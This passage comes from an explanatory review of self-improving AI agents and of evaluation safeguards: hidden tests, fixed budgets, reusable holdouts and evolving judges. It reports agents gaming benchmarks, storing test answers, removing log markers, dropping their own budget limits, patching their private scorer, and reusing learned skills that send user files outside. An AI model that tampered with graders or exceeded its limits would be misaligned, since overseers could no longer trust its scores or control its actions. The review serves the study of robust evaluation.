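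In the fresh sessions, agents did something harmful in 13.1% of tasks on average. The rate was 1.5% when benign tasks had replaced the malicious ones during learning, so in this experiment ordinary practice rarely produced a skill that was harmful by itself. This is compatible with the prompt-injection result, where the overly broad rule does damage only after an attacker plants an instruction.

Mao and colleagues then compared ways of checking skills, both when the agent writes them and when it reuses them. The table shows one agent's results from the fresh sessions, averaged over two skill-writing methods.

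| Checks on skills | Harmful tasks | Successful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| Safety | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| Safety, with protection for useful steps | 5.3% | 52.0% |

An unmeasured property improved in the second row, where harm fell by more than half although the checks used only evidence of usefulness. Steps such as sending a user's files to an outside address probably added nothing to the benign tasks, so trimming for usefulness removed some of them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding gains also carried over to models and benchmarks that its loop never scored. Safety checks reduced harm further but at first removed useful steps too. The two safety rows differ by only about two harmful tasks in 150, so protecting the useful steps reduced safety little or not at all.

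### Noise in what the agent learns from

Benchmarks usually give an agent a short, clear request and only the files it needs. In real use, requests include irrelevant background and folders contain old versions of files. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RSE-Bench, a benchmark that measures how such noise affects agents that write their own skills. Each noisy task has the same correct answer as the original, and the evidence needed to find it remains available.

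The researchers ran three skill-writing methods with two models on six existing benchmarks. Learning from clean material raised the average score by 2.6 to 6.5 points, depending on the method and model. They then repeated the learning with one kind of noise at a time and tested the resulting skills on clean tasks. The last column shows how much of the total gain from clean material remained.

| Noise | What it does | Gain that remained |
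|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Adds irrelevant background or unhelpful suggestions to the request | 42.1% |
| Evidence | Adds outdated, similar or irrelevant material to what the agent searches | 25.5% |
| Record | Deletes about a quarter of the text in the log of each attempt | 34.4% |
| Binding | Pairs some logs with the result of a different attempt | 35.5% |

Record and binding noise affect only what the skill-writer learns about the attempts, not the attempts themselves, but they did as much damage as noise in the tasks. In two methods that the researchers checked in detail, binding noise affected only 15% and 21% of the skill-writer's inputs, so a modest number of misfiled results may be enough to spoil much of the learning.

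A closer study on SpreadsheetBench tested whether learning under clean conditions prepares an agent for noisy tasks. It used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and ACE, a method that maintains a list of written rules.

| Agent | Clean tasks | Noisy instructions | Noisy evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 79.58 | 83.75 | 82.50 |
| Evolved on clean tasks | 90.00 | 77.50 | 78.75 |
| Evolved with noisy instructions | 74.58 | 71.25 | not tested |
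| Evolved with noisy evidence | 74.17 | not tested | 70.00 |

Evolving the agent on clean tasks raised its score on clean tasks by about 10 points, but it did worse than the initial agent when the instructions or the evidence were noisy. Testing on held-out clean tasks would have shown only the gain. Agents that practised with the same noise scored lowest of all.

The size of the reversal is uncertain because these scores probably vary by several points by chance. The initial agent scored about 4 points higher with noisy instructions, which should not have helped it. Chance could more easily explain the evolved agent's 6.25-point deficit against the initial agent than its fall from 90.00 to 77.50. The problem also depends on the method, since agents evolved by SkillOpt with the same model averaged 77.7 over the six benchmarks with or without noisy instructions.

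Yu and colleagues' case studies suggest that skills can be brittle because they keep a precaution or an assumption but lose the condition that made it appropriate. In one case, an agent that had learned from noisy material misread rows that were already filled in and overwrote the formula for the total, making a correct answer wrong.

### Skills that help some tasks and harm others

An average score can hide damage even on the tasks it covers. *SkillsVote* (2026) reports that on hard Terminal-Bench tasks, an agent given its whole skill library gained 3.3 points from tasks that improved and lost 6.7 from tasks that got worse. When the system chose skills to suit each task, the gains and losses were 6.0 points each, so the average stayed the same even though results on many individual tasks changed.

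In *Not All Skills Help* (2026), over 90% of 103 skills seemed to help on some of 15 tasks and hurt on others. Part of that spread is probably noise, since 15 uncertain estimates will vary even for a skill that has no effect. But hiding the skills with the highest estimated benefit lowered performance by 4.7 points, so the estimates contained some information.

How well a skill works also depends on the attempts it was written from. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, wrote skills from different mixtures of successful and failed attempts. Skills based only on failures did worse than no skills in all six combinations of agent and benchmark, by 2 to 11 points. Liu and colleagues found failures the more useful feedback, but their loop tested each new skill before keeping it. A failed attempt shows what went wrong but not what works, so the lesson drawn from it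 needs testing.

A bad skill can also influence later skills. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a mistaken rule leads to mistaken actions, and the agent then derives the same rule from the record of those actions. ExpeL, an existing method that stores written lessons, lowered the success rate of Llama-4-Scout on simulated household chores from 29.3% to 7.2%, but raised that of Qwen3-Coder-Next from 70.4% to 88.0%. The paper's alternative keeps the records of past attempts, writes fresh guidance for each task and discards it afterwards, so no written rule stays in force by default. Mistakes can still pass from one task to the next through the records. This alternative had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark.

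### Checking skills before the agent uses them

Deleting a bad skill may come too late if the agent has already built other skills from it. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu et al., 2026) tested this on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. One agent added every new skill to its library. The other admitted a skill only if it had the right format, did not lower the success rate on 14 separate tasks, and passed a model's review for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. It then used only the admitted skills that improved results in combination. An agent with three hand-written skills solved 46% of the tasks.

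| Round | Success, all skills admitted | Skills in use | Success, skills checked first | Skills in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

Removing the eight skills that had caused the most obvious harm recovered only about 2 of the 12 points lost after round 3. Removing their descendants as well recovered about 7. Finding the descendants requires a record of which skills were in use when the agent wrote each new one. Skill libraries don't normally include this record, though keeping it would take little effort.

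The experiment supports checking skills early, but the table overstates the benefit. Its scores come from the same 50 tasks the agents learned from, and the drop from 62% to 50% is only six tasks. On 25 tasks not used for learning or checking, the checked library raised the success rate from 32% to 44%, a gain of three tasks. The unchecked library also did not harm the agent on every kind of task. On 200 simpler command-line tasks, it still did much better than the hand-written skills (65.5% against 57.5%), and the checked library reached 69.0%.

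Running the agent on separate tasks was the most valuable check. Removing it lowered the final score by 10 points, compared with 4 for the model's review and 2 for the format check. However, with 14 tasks, this check can catch only skills that do serious damage. *SkillCommit* (2026) describes a related safeguard, in which the system broadens a skill's scope only if the broader version still works on the cases the original was based on. It has the same limit, since replaying known cases can't guarantee that the skill works on every input in its broader scope.

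### Signs of brittleness

A brittle agent often performs worse when its tasks change in ways that shouldn't matter. The simplest check is to reword the requests, add a few irrelevant files, and run both the evolved agent and the original on the altered tasks. Without the original for comparison, a drop in the evolved agent's score could just mean that the altered tasks are harder.

Gains from self-improvement can also depend on task order. The two memory-writing methods in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* had looked successful partly because web-browsing benchmarks tend to present easy tasks first. On WebArena, the agent without memory solved about 75% of the earliest tasks and under 40% of later ones, so the methods could build their memories from early successes. In one shuffled order, the two methods solved 49.1% and 49.8% of the tasks, while the agent without memory averaged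 54.8%. The methods also increased variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons and reduced it in 5. Each comparison used only three runs, so the overall pattern is more informative than any single figure.

Part of the cause was visible in the memories. The agent could only use a browser, but the model writing its memories lacked this information and kept recommending programming interfaces. It also advised asking the user for confirmation, although no user was there to answer, which could leave the agent waiting until time ran out. When a map site failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated the straight-line distance over the Earth's surface with a formula. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the method entered memory, and the earlier it did, the more often the agent used it. Giving the memory-writing model the grading criteria, error messages and a description of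 the environment raised the success rate in that shuffled order from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below that of the agent without memory.

Rules like these are visible to anyone who reads the evolved agent. A reviewer can look for instructions that assume tools the agent won't have, that name a benchmark's answer format, as many of the shortcuts in the previous section did, or that affect when the agent stops. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a skill that ended with a step to commit and document the work. The agent stopped there, while the same agent without the skill went on to validate its work, which it needed to do to pass the tests. This is a single pair of runs, but a reviewer looking for the fault could see it in the skill's text.

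Code that nobody can explain is a weaker sign, because a loop is under little pressure to remove code that doesn't lower the score. A reviewer can delete the code and rerun the evaluation. If the score falls, the code does something that the reviewer should understand before deploying the agent. If the score stays the same, the code may be useless, or it may guard against a danger that doesn't arise in any of the tasks.

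## Designing an evaluator that is hard to game

A well-designed evaluator can stop many faults from scoring well, whereas a reviewer who reads an evolved agent finds faults only after the loop has accepted them. Every safeguard has a drawback, usually that it costs money or withholds information that would have helped the proposer.

### What the agent can edit and see

The grading code and everything else the score depends on should be kept where the agent can't change them. Otherwise an agent can interfere with the measurement, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did when it removed the log markers. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the loop can edit the agent and its proposer but not the scoring code. For example, when the agent writes the reward formula for training a simulated robot, separate code scores the robot's movement, so the formula can't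 directly raise the score. This separation takes extra engineering, and a person has to fix any faults in the grader because the loop can't.

The evaluator should also hide from the agent the tests it uses to choose between versions. In SpecBench, one C compiler passed 97% of the visible tests by storing their answers, a trick that fails on tests the agent has never seen. But hiding tests leaves the agent with less feedback to guide its repairs.

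More thorough visible tests are not a reliable substitute. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, some of them about as hard as the hidden tests. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 points to 9 for a database, but grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed for several other programs. The extra tests seem to help when the agent could already do the work but had no signal that the work mattered.

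### A fixed budget and varied tasks

Without a fixed budget, a rewrite can win just by making more attempts at each task. Giving every version the same budget prevents this, provided that code outside the agent enforces it. In STOP, rewrites often dropped the limits written into their own code. However, the loop will then reject ideas that help only at a higher budget.

Using varied tasks limits how much a shortcut in one type of task can raise the overall score. Suppose the tasks come from three equally weighted families, and a rewrite exploits a flaw in one family to gain 30 points there. The average rises by 10 points, which is still more than most real improvements add, so each family's score is worth checking separately. Varied tasks also make the evaluation more expensive, and each family needs a grader, which may have its own flaws.

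### AIDE², a loop with public and hidden scores

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, which the company Weco AI published in September 2026, describes a system called AIDE² that combines these safeguards. It has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent *a* tries to improve a program, such as one that trains a machine-learning model. It writes each new candidate from the earlier ones and their public scores:

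*x*ᵢ = *a*(*x*₀, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁; public scores of *x*₀, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁).

The agent has a fixed dollar budget for each task *t*, which covers both model tokens and the cost of running its programs. When the budget runs out, it returns one solution *x̂*ₜ of its own choosing. The evaluator scores that solution on private data that the agent never sees, and the agent's grade is the average over all *T* tasks:

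*g*(*a*) = (1/*T*) Σ private score of *x̂*ₜ.

In the outer loop, another agent *a*ᵒᵘᵗ reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the incumbent:

*a*ₖ = *a*ᵒᵘᵗ(*a*₀, …, *a*ₖ₋₁; *g*(*a*₀), …, *g*(*a*ₖ₋₁)).

The incumbent is always the version with the highest grade so far. Public scores guide the search within each task, but private scores determine which agent becomes the incumbent. An agent whose solutions fit only the public data therefore gets a poor grade.

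The tasks came from machine-learning engineering, programming-contest optimisation and improving other agents' harnesses. The starting agent, AIDE₀, was a simplified research agent that always built on its highest-scoring candidate. The outer loop used Claude Opus 4.7 to run an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The agents under test used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, because testing agents cost far more than proposing them.

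The main run took eight days and produced 100 versions, including the first. The loop accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, switches between five strategies for drafting solutions and gives the model a short summary of past attempts instead of the full history that AIDE₀ provided.

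Hiding the deciding score changed what the loop accepted. Among the rejected rewrites that received a grade, about a quarter had beaten the incumbent on the public score. Some of those disagreements were probably noise, and several rewrites scored only 0.004 to 0.007 below the incumbent's private grade, a small gap compared with the variation between runs. The final grade of 0.778 is also the highest of up to 100 noisy measurements, so it probably overstates the agent's performance.

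The researchers therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in selection. MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, FML-Bench uses research codebases, and the WeatherBench 2 task is to improve a physics-based weather model. Only the weather task was unlike anything in the selection set. The table gives each score with its standard error.

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
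|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

AIDE₈₅ improved on the starting agent by more than three standard errors on three benchmarks. On the weather task, it led by 2.6 standard errors, based on three runs on a single problem. Its advantage over the human-built agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. The last two accepted rewrites, at steps 63 and 85, also brought a clear gain only on ALE-Bench, since AIDE₄₇ did about as well as AIDE₈₅ on the other three benchmarks.

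Weco also ran an "ignition test" to see whether a self-improved agent is better at running the improvement loop than the agent that produced it. AIDE₄₇ and the human-built agent each served as the outer-loop agent in three 50-step runs, always starting with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to improve. The average final grades were nearly equal, at 0.780 for AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 for the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-built agent after about 40, but with three runs each, the researchers called the result inconclusive.

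### A fall in gaming that the loop did not select for

The same agents also gamed less on a kind of task outside the selection set. Each agent wrote fast code for graphics processors (kernels) and saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then tested 38 combinations of these kernels and programs that train neural networks. They counted a combination as gaming if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast by itself but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there.

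AIDE₀ gamed in 55% of cases, AIDE₄₇ in 39% and AIDE₈₅ in 32%. The human-built agent's rate was 39%. The fall from 55% to 32% is nine cases out of 38. If the cases are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.55 × 0.45/38 + 0.32 × 0.68/38) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 points, so the drop is about two standard errors. The true uncertainty could be larger, because one kernel can appear in several training programs, or smaller, because both agents faced the same cases.

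As in the earlier KernelBench study, the measure also counts some honest work as gaming, because a faster kernel may be only a small part of training. Conversely, it can't count an agent as gaming a kernel if the agent fails to make that kernel faster.

Selecting on private scores may have favoured agents that write more robust solutions. AIDE₈₅ also tells the model in every coding prompt that a private test will score its work and that it should prefer robust approaches, which could have had the same effect. The researchers don't know which rewrites were responsible. A run that selected on public scores would help show whether the private scores made the difference, but there was no such run. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one lineage of agents.

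### Inspecting suspicious jumps

A sudden jump in the score can be a breakthrough or an exploit, and reading the change that caused it may show which. A long run produces more than anyone can read, so using a model to review the changes is appealing.

Zhao and colleagues tested this idea on KernelBench and ALE-Bench in an appendix to SpecBench. In their version, called retrospection, the model reviews the search so far, including the changes and their scores, and judges whether the search is exploiting the benchmark. If so, the warning goes into later prompts. One variant ran this review with a fixed probability after each step, and another ran it whenever the public score reached a new best. The table shows the share of optimisations that improved the public score without improving the hidden one.

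| When the review happens | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing every new best result reduced gaming by 19 points on KernelBench but increased it by 21 points on ALE-Bench. Part of the pattern is probably chance, since there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% doesn't. ALE-Bench contributed only ten problems, and the rates for individual models there had error margins of 6 to 19 points without retrospection.

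Retrospection is also weak by design because its warning is only advice, and the search still picks the candidate with the best public score. A reviewer outside the loop who can veto a version has more power, but the review delays the run and sometimes blocks a real breakthrough.

A model could hold that veto, but the evidence on how well models spot gaming is mixed. Zhao and colleagues cite the EvilGenie benchmark, on which model judges detected gaming better than held-out tests did. They also cite TRACE, a set of 517 records of agents at work that covers 54 kinds of exploit, and GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the exploits in it. If a judge had a 63% chance of catching each exploit, independently of the others, and a loop tried five different ones, the chance that at least one got through would be about 90%. Judges may be even less useful for ranking honest candidates, since those that Zeng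 and colleagues tested chose the better of two candidates no more often than chance.

### Repairing a flaw and scoring again

The rewritten agent, AIDE₈₅, included a small patch to its own evaluator. One task's private scoring script crashed on all of its test cases whenever any single case failed, and the patch prevented this. The researchers present it as an example of a loop fixing a broken evaluation when it could have exploited it.

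The repair was useful, but it also suggests that the agent's code could affect the private scoring, which a separate grader should prevent. A harmful change could have affected the scoring in the same way. The repair also makes grades from before and after it hard to compare, because a solution that failed one case could now earn credit for the others. Some of the rise in the grade may therefore have come from the repaired script, although the gains on the four outside benchmarks don't depend on it.

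A safer procedure is to report the fault, have a person repair the evaluator itself, and score the incumbent and its rivals again. If the loop has saved every solution, the repaired evaluator can often score them without running the agents again. Re-scoring can change which existing version is best, but it can't recover improvements the loop might have found from different parents. Finding the flaw earlier in a run therefore wastes less of the search.

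### How a hidden score leaks

A score hidden from the agent can still influence the agent's design. In AIDE², the outer-loop agent reads the private grade of every earlier version. Even a loop that reveals only whether it accepted a rewrite leaks a little information about the hidden tasks with each decision.

Small hints about a hidden test add up quickly. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows nothing about them submits 200 sheets of random answers, learning only whether each sheet scored above 50%. They keep the 100 or so sheets that did and answer each question by majority vote among them. The kept sheets score about 51.3% on average, but the majority vote scores about 60%. Those majority-vote answers would still score only about 50% on a new set of questions.

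Competition organisers face this problem when contestants submit many entries to a public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, observed that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. If an entry beats the previous best by more than a set step η, their alternative, the Ladder, publishes the new score rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 5 points, nearly all the random answer sheets would get the same reply, so their author would learn almost nothing.

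Blum and Hardt proved that for *k* submissions and *n* test items, the published best score is within an error of order

(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

of the true best score with high probability, however cleverly the contestant uses the replies. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*).

The reusable holdout of Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, answers a broader set of questions. The user works freely with a training set and can ask about the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each proposed measurement, Thresholdout compares the averages on the two sets:

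- If they differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, it returns the training average, so the user learns only that the two roughly agree.
- If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget *B*. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the user has overfitted the training set *B* times. The holdout set must have on the order of

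(ln(*m*/β)/τ²) × min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ))}

items for *m* questions. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

They also gave a simpler argument for a loop that only accepts or rejects each version. Because the number of possible sequences of replies is limited, the proposer could have reached only a limited number of versions, and a large enough test is accurate for all of them at once. If the loop tests 100 versions and accepts at most seven, there are about 200 billion versions it might have tested, but the required number of tasks grows only with the logarithm of this figure.

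The table puts numbers into these bounds for 100 versions, an error of at most 10 points and 95% confidence.

| What the loop reveals | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the end, with all versions written in advance | about 415 |
| Only acceptance or rejection, with at most seven acceptances | about 1,500 |
| Ladder scores, with a step of 5 points | about 40,000 |
| Thresholdout answers, with a budget of 10 | about 14 million |

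The figures for the Ladder and Thresholdout are large partly because the proofs use loose constants, and Thresholdout guarantees more than the Ladder, which tracks only the best score. Still, most of the agent benchmarks discussed here have 500 tasks or fewer, too few for any guarantee that holds when a loop learns from its results. The proposer should therefore learn as little as possible about the deciding tasks and get detailed feedback from separate ones.

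The guarantees also cover the worst possible use of the replies. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in real submissions to a Kaggle competition, and the Ladder's ranking didn't differ significantly from the ordinary one. A proposer that isn't trying to reconstruct the hidden answers will usually overfit far less than the bounds allow.

Later work refined both methods. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the reusable holdout can handle only about *n*² bad hypotheses, and proposes a version that returns only yes or no. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds. An archive that tracks a separate best score for each branch may have the same weakness, because each branch acts like another account.

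All these results assume that the hidden tasks are drawn at random from the work the agent will eventually do, and that the grader's verdicts are correct. The checks limit overfitting, but an agent that exploits a faulty grader would pass all of them.

### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

Research papers and mathematical proofs often have no tests to hide, so grading them takes a judge. If the judge is a model with fixed standards, the self-improvement loop can exploit them. In one experiment by Iacob and colleagues, an AI paper writer evolved against the same model reviewer throughout. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although it agreed with human decisions on other papers only 78% of the time.

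The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes the judge during the run. It divides the search into epochs, and one frozen judge scores the agents throughout each epoch. Meanwhile, the loop evolves challenger judges and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of items with known verdicts. The anchors are human accept-or-reject decisions for papers, human grades for olympiad proofs, and accepted and rejected changes for code. At the end of an epoch, a challenger replaces the current judge if it scores higher on the anchor.

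That score is deliberately conservative. For a judge with *S* correct verdicts and *F* wrong ones, it is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution. A judge that got 8 of 10 right scores 0.53, while one that got 70 of 100 right scores about 0.62, so a few lucky verdicts are not enough to win.

Scores from different judges are not comparable. When a new judge takes over, the loop deletes every record that depended on the old one and keeps the rest, such as test results. It re-scores an old agent's saved work only if the search returns to that agent. The gap between checkpoints doubles each time, which limits the total number of reprocessed records to twice the evaluation budget. In a run without deletion, outdated records piled up and the loop stopped replacing its judge.

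Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a search that chose parents the same way but kept its judges fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the system's coder solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) and the fixed-judge coder solved 21 (75.0%), a difference of only two tasks. On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166.

It is also doubtful that better judging produced the DeepSWE lead. The winning coder appeared before the code reviewer was replaced for the last time, and until then every reviewer the researchers checked had accepted over 80% of the patches that failed the tests. The final reviewer was much stricter. On 337 patches that it and an earlier reviewer both judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, compared with 85% for the earlier reviewer, but also only 47% of the passing ones, compared with 89%.

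The gain in paper writing was larger. A panel of four model reviewers accepted 38.8% of the evolved writer's papers and 21.8% of the fixed-judge writer's, at a similar search cost. Without the one reviewer that came from the evolving system, the rates were 42.0% and 25.7%, so the gain doesn't depend on that reviewer. But no human expert read the papers, and the four reviewers hardly agreed with one another, with acceptance rates for the evolved writer's 100 papers ranging from 2% to 81%.

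An anchor tests a judge only on the kind of work the anchor contains. The fixed-judge search also evolved a reviewer, which matched 88% of human decisions on human-written papers but accepted machine-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this bias, the Red Queen system collects the machine-written papers that an outgoing reviewer accepted and rewards its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind, with 80% accuracy on the human-written papers. Equal acceptance rates are right only if the two kinds of paper are equally good, and the loop treats every collected paper as bad even though nobody has checked it.

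Agents and judges can also drift together as each adapts to the other's habits. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak, noisy or biased anchor allows this, and their proof-writing experiment may show it. On 20 olympiad problems, the grader that evolved alongside the prover gave full marks to 12 of its proofs, while two other graders gave full marks to 8 and 9. All three graders gave full marks to 11 proofs by a human-designed prover. Without the co-evolved grader's marks, the evolved prover's average fell from 4.33 to 4.03 out of 7, slightly below the human-designed prover's 4.08. A difference of three or four proofs is weak evidence, but the comparison is easy to repeat in any system that evolves agents and judges together, as long as at least one grader has taken no part in the search.

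## Checking whether a reported improvement is real

Someone who reads a paper or takes over a finished run can't change how the loop scored its candidates, but they can still test the agents it produced. The table lists six checks in a sensible order. Each rules out a different reason, other than real improvement, for a higher score.

| Check | False explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Score the first and last agents on unused tasks | The loop kept a lucky score or fitted its selection tasks |
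| Repeat the whole run | One run happened to go well |
| Compare at equal compute | The same budget spent on extra attempts would have done as well |
| Try other benchmarks and models | The gain depends on one benchmark or one model |
| Read the changed code and instructions | The agent memorised answers or learned a shortcut |
| Repair any evaluator flaw and score again | The grader rewarded something other than better work |

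### Scoring both agents on unused tasks

The starting agent and the final agent should attempt the same new tasks the same number of times. The starting agent needs a new score too, because its original score may have been low by chance. Rerunning both agents on the old tasks would correct for luck in the original scores, but not for any overfitting to those tasks.

A task counts as unused only if it did not influence any choice, including choices made after the loop stopped. Chen and colleagues audited 114 studies of self-improving systems. Of the 90 that presented their own system as recursively self-improving, 14 also used the evaluation tasks for selection, for example to choose which version to report.

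Best candidates tend to score lower when they are evaluated again. In Athanor, one of the systems in the audit, the first evaluation of a best candidate beat the average of its later evaluations in 19 of 23 cases. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.3% of the time. The new test also has to be large enough, and a 64-item audit like Hu and Tang's can't confirm a gain of a few points.

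### Measuring the gain when nothing improves

A reported gain means little until the reader knows how large a gain the same procedure would report if every rewrite were useless. Chen and colleagues calculate this for a simple case. A loop scores the starting agent and *N* candidates, all equally good, with independent and normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. It accepts any candidate that beats the current best. On average it reports a gain of

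σκ,

where κ is the expected maximum from the winner's-curse formula, here for *N* + 1 draws. With 99 candidates, the false gain is 2.5σ and the loop accepts about four of them. It grows with the number of candidates scored, however many rounds they are spread over. On unused tasks, the average gain is zero.

In real loops, unlike in this model, harmful rewrites make the false gain smaller, and errors that all the candidates share partly cancel out. It is therefore better to measure the false gain than to assume it.

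In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked whether improvements were real in self-training, where a model's weights change as it learns from its own answers. They ran the same evaluation on the trained versions of Qwen3-8B and on an untrained copy, so any change the untrained copy showed had to come from the measurement. Their method also applies to loops that rewrite a harness, although their figures don't.

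The untrained copy answered each of 200 mathematics problems once in each of two evaluations at temperature zero. Between the evaluations, six answers changed from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong. Most of the changes came from how servers batch requests. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time reduced changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

Another measure counts the problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once afterwards. By this measure, the untrained copy "learned" 7 of 25 problems. Requiring two correct answers removed all seven, but when Xu and colleagues made 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of initially unsolved problems as learned. A single measurement of the false gain is therefore noisy, and in their data the estimate took about nine evaluations of the untrained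 model to settle.

The final test pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model and compared each problem's later success rate with that pool. It found no improvements when the untrained model was tested against itself, but it still detected real ones. Training on a stronger model's answers improved the success rate on 33 to 37 of 60 competition problems in three runs, while training on the model's own majority answers improved it on 19, 4 and 4.

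For an agent loop, the equivalent is to score the unchanged starting agent many times, treat each score as if it came from a new candidate, and apply the loop's own acceptance rule. About ten scores are enough for a rough estimate of σ. Only 17 of the 90 studies in the audit reported any control of this general kind, such as a loop with shuffled feedback.

### Repeating the whole run

Testing on held-out tasks can show that one particular agent improved, but not that the method would produce another good one. Whether it would hardly matters to someone who only wants to deploy that agent. A paper that recommends the method needs to include repeated runs from the same starting agent and report all of them.

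Suppose the agents from independent runs differ in true quality by a standard deviation of 4 points, and one run produces an agent 6 points better than the starting agent. Even with perfect measurement, the method's average gain could plausibly lie between −2 and 14 points. Four runs would halve the width of that range. The run-count formula given earlier also accounts for evaluation noise.

A single run can mislead. In *Phantom Gains*, three runs of the same majority-vote method changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points, so a paper with only the first run would have reported progress. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, agents were run three times on 180 tasks about a code-hosting site. The best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without a memory and by 7.8 points with one of the memory methods. That method's average gain of 1.5 points over the whole benchmark, with the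 tasks in their usual order, was not statistically significant.

### Comparing at equal compute

A loop may use thousands of task attempts, which could instead go into solving the tasks directly by trying each one several times and keeping the best answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rewriting the harness beats this alternative.

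The experiment compared four methods on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, using three models and giving each method five attempts per task. The first method made five independent attempts. The second made them in sequence, with each attempt given a summary of the previous one. The third, harness evolution, ran all the tasks once, revised a harness shared by all of them, and repeated this until it had tried five versions. The fourth revised the harness separately for each task. All four began with a very plain harness whose only tool was for running commands. The evolution method was AHE, with its search for ready-made harnesses switched off because that search could have imported solutions tuned to the benchmark.

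The table gives success rates averaged over the models. In the middle column, nobody could see the test results, so a model chose among the independent attempts and the other methods returned their last attempt. In the right-hand column, a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed its tests.

| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
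| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts in sequence | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Shared harness, evolved | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness revised for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Evolving a shared harness did worse than simple repetition in both settings. The 79.0% figure came mainly from allowing five attempts. With a single attempt, the evolved harness solved 69.7%, only 2.1 points more than the original.

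This comparison slightly understates the value of harness evolution, because an evolved harness can be reused. The search took 445 attempts, and handling 10,000 later tasks with one attempt each would take 10,000 more. Making five attempts at each of those tasks would take 50,000. A better harness could therefore be worth the search even if it did worse than making five attempts per task on the original 89 tasks.

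The evolved harness did not help on new tasks, which is the more important test. The researchers evolved it on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose a version, and tested that version on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after. Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting, but the harness had barely improved on its own search tasks either, so an equally good explanation is that the search found almost nothing. The search produced only five versions, compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds, and a test on 34 tasks could easily miss a gain of 2 or 3 percentage points.

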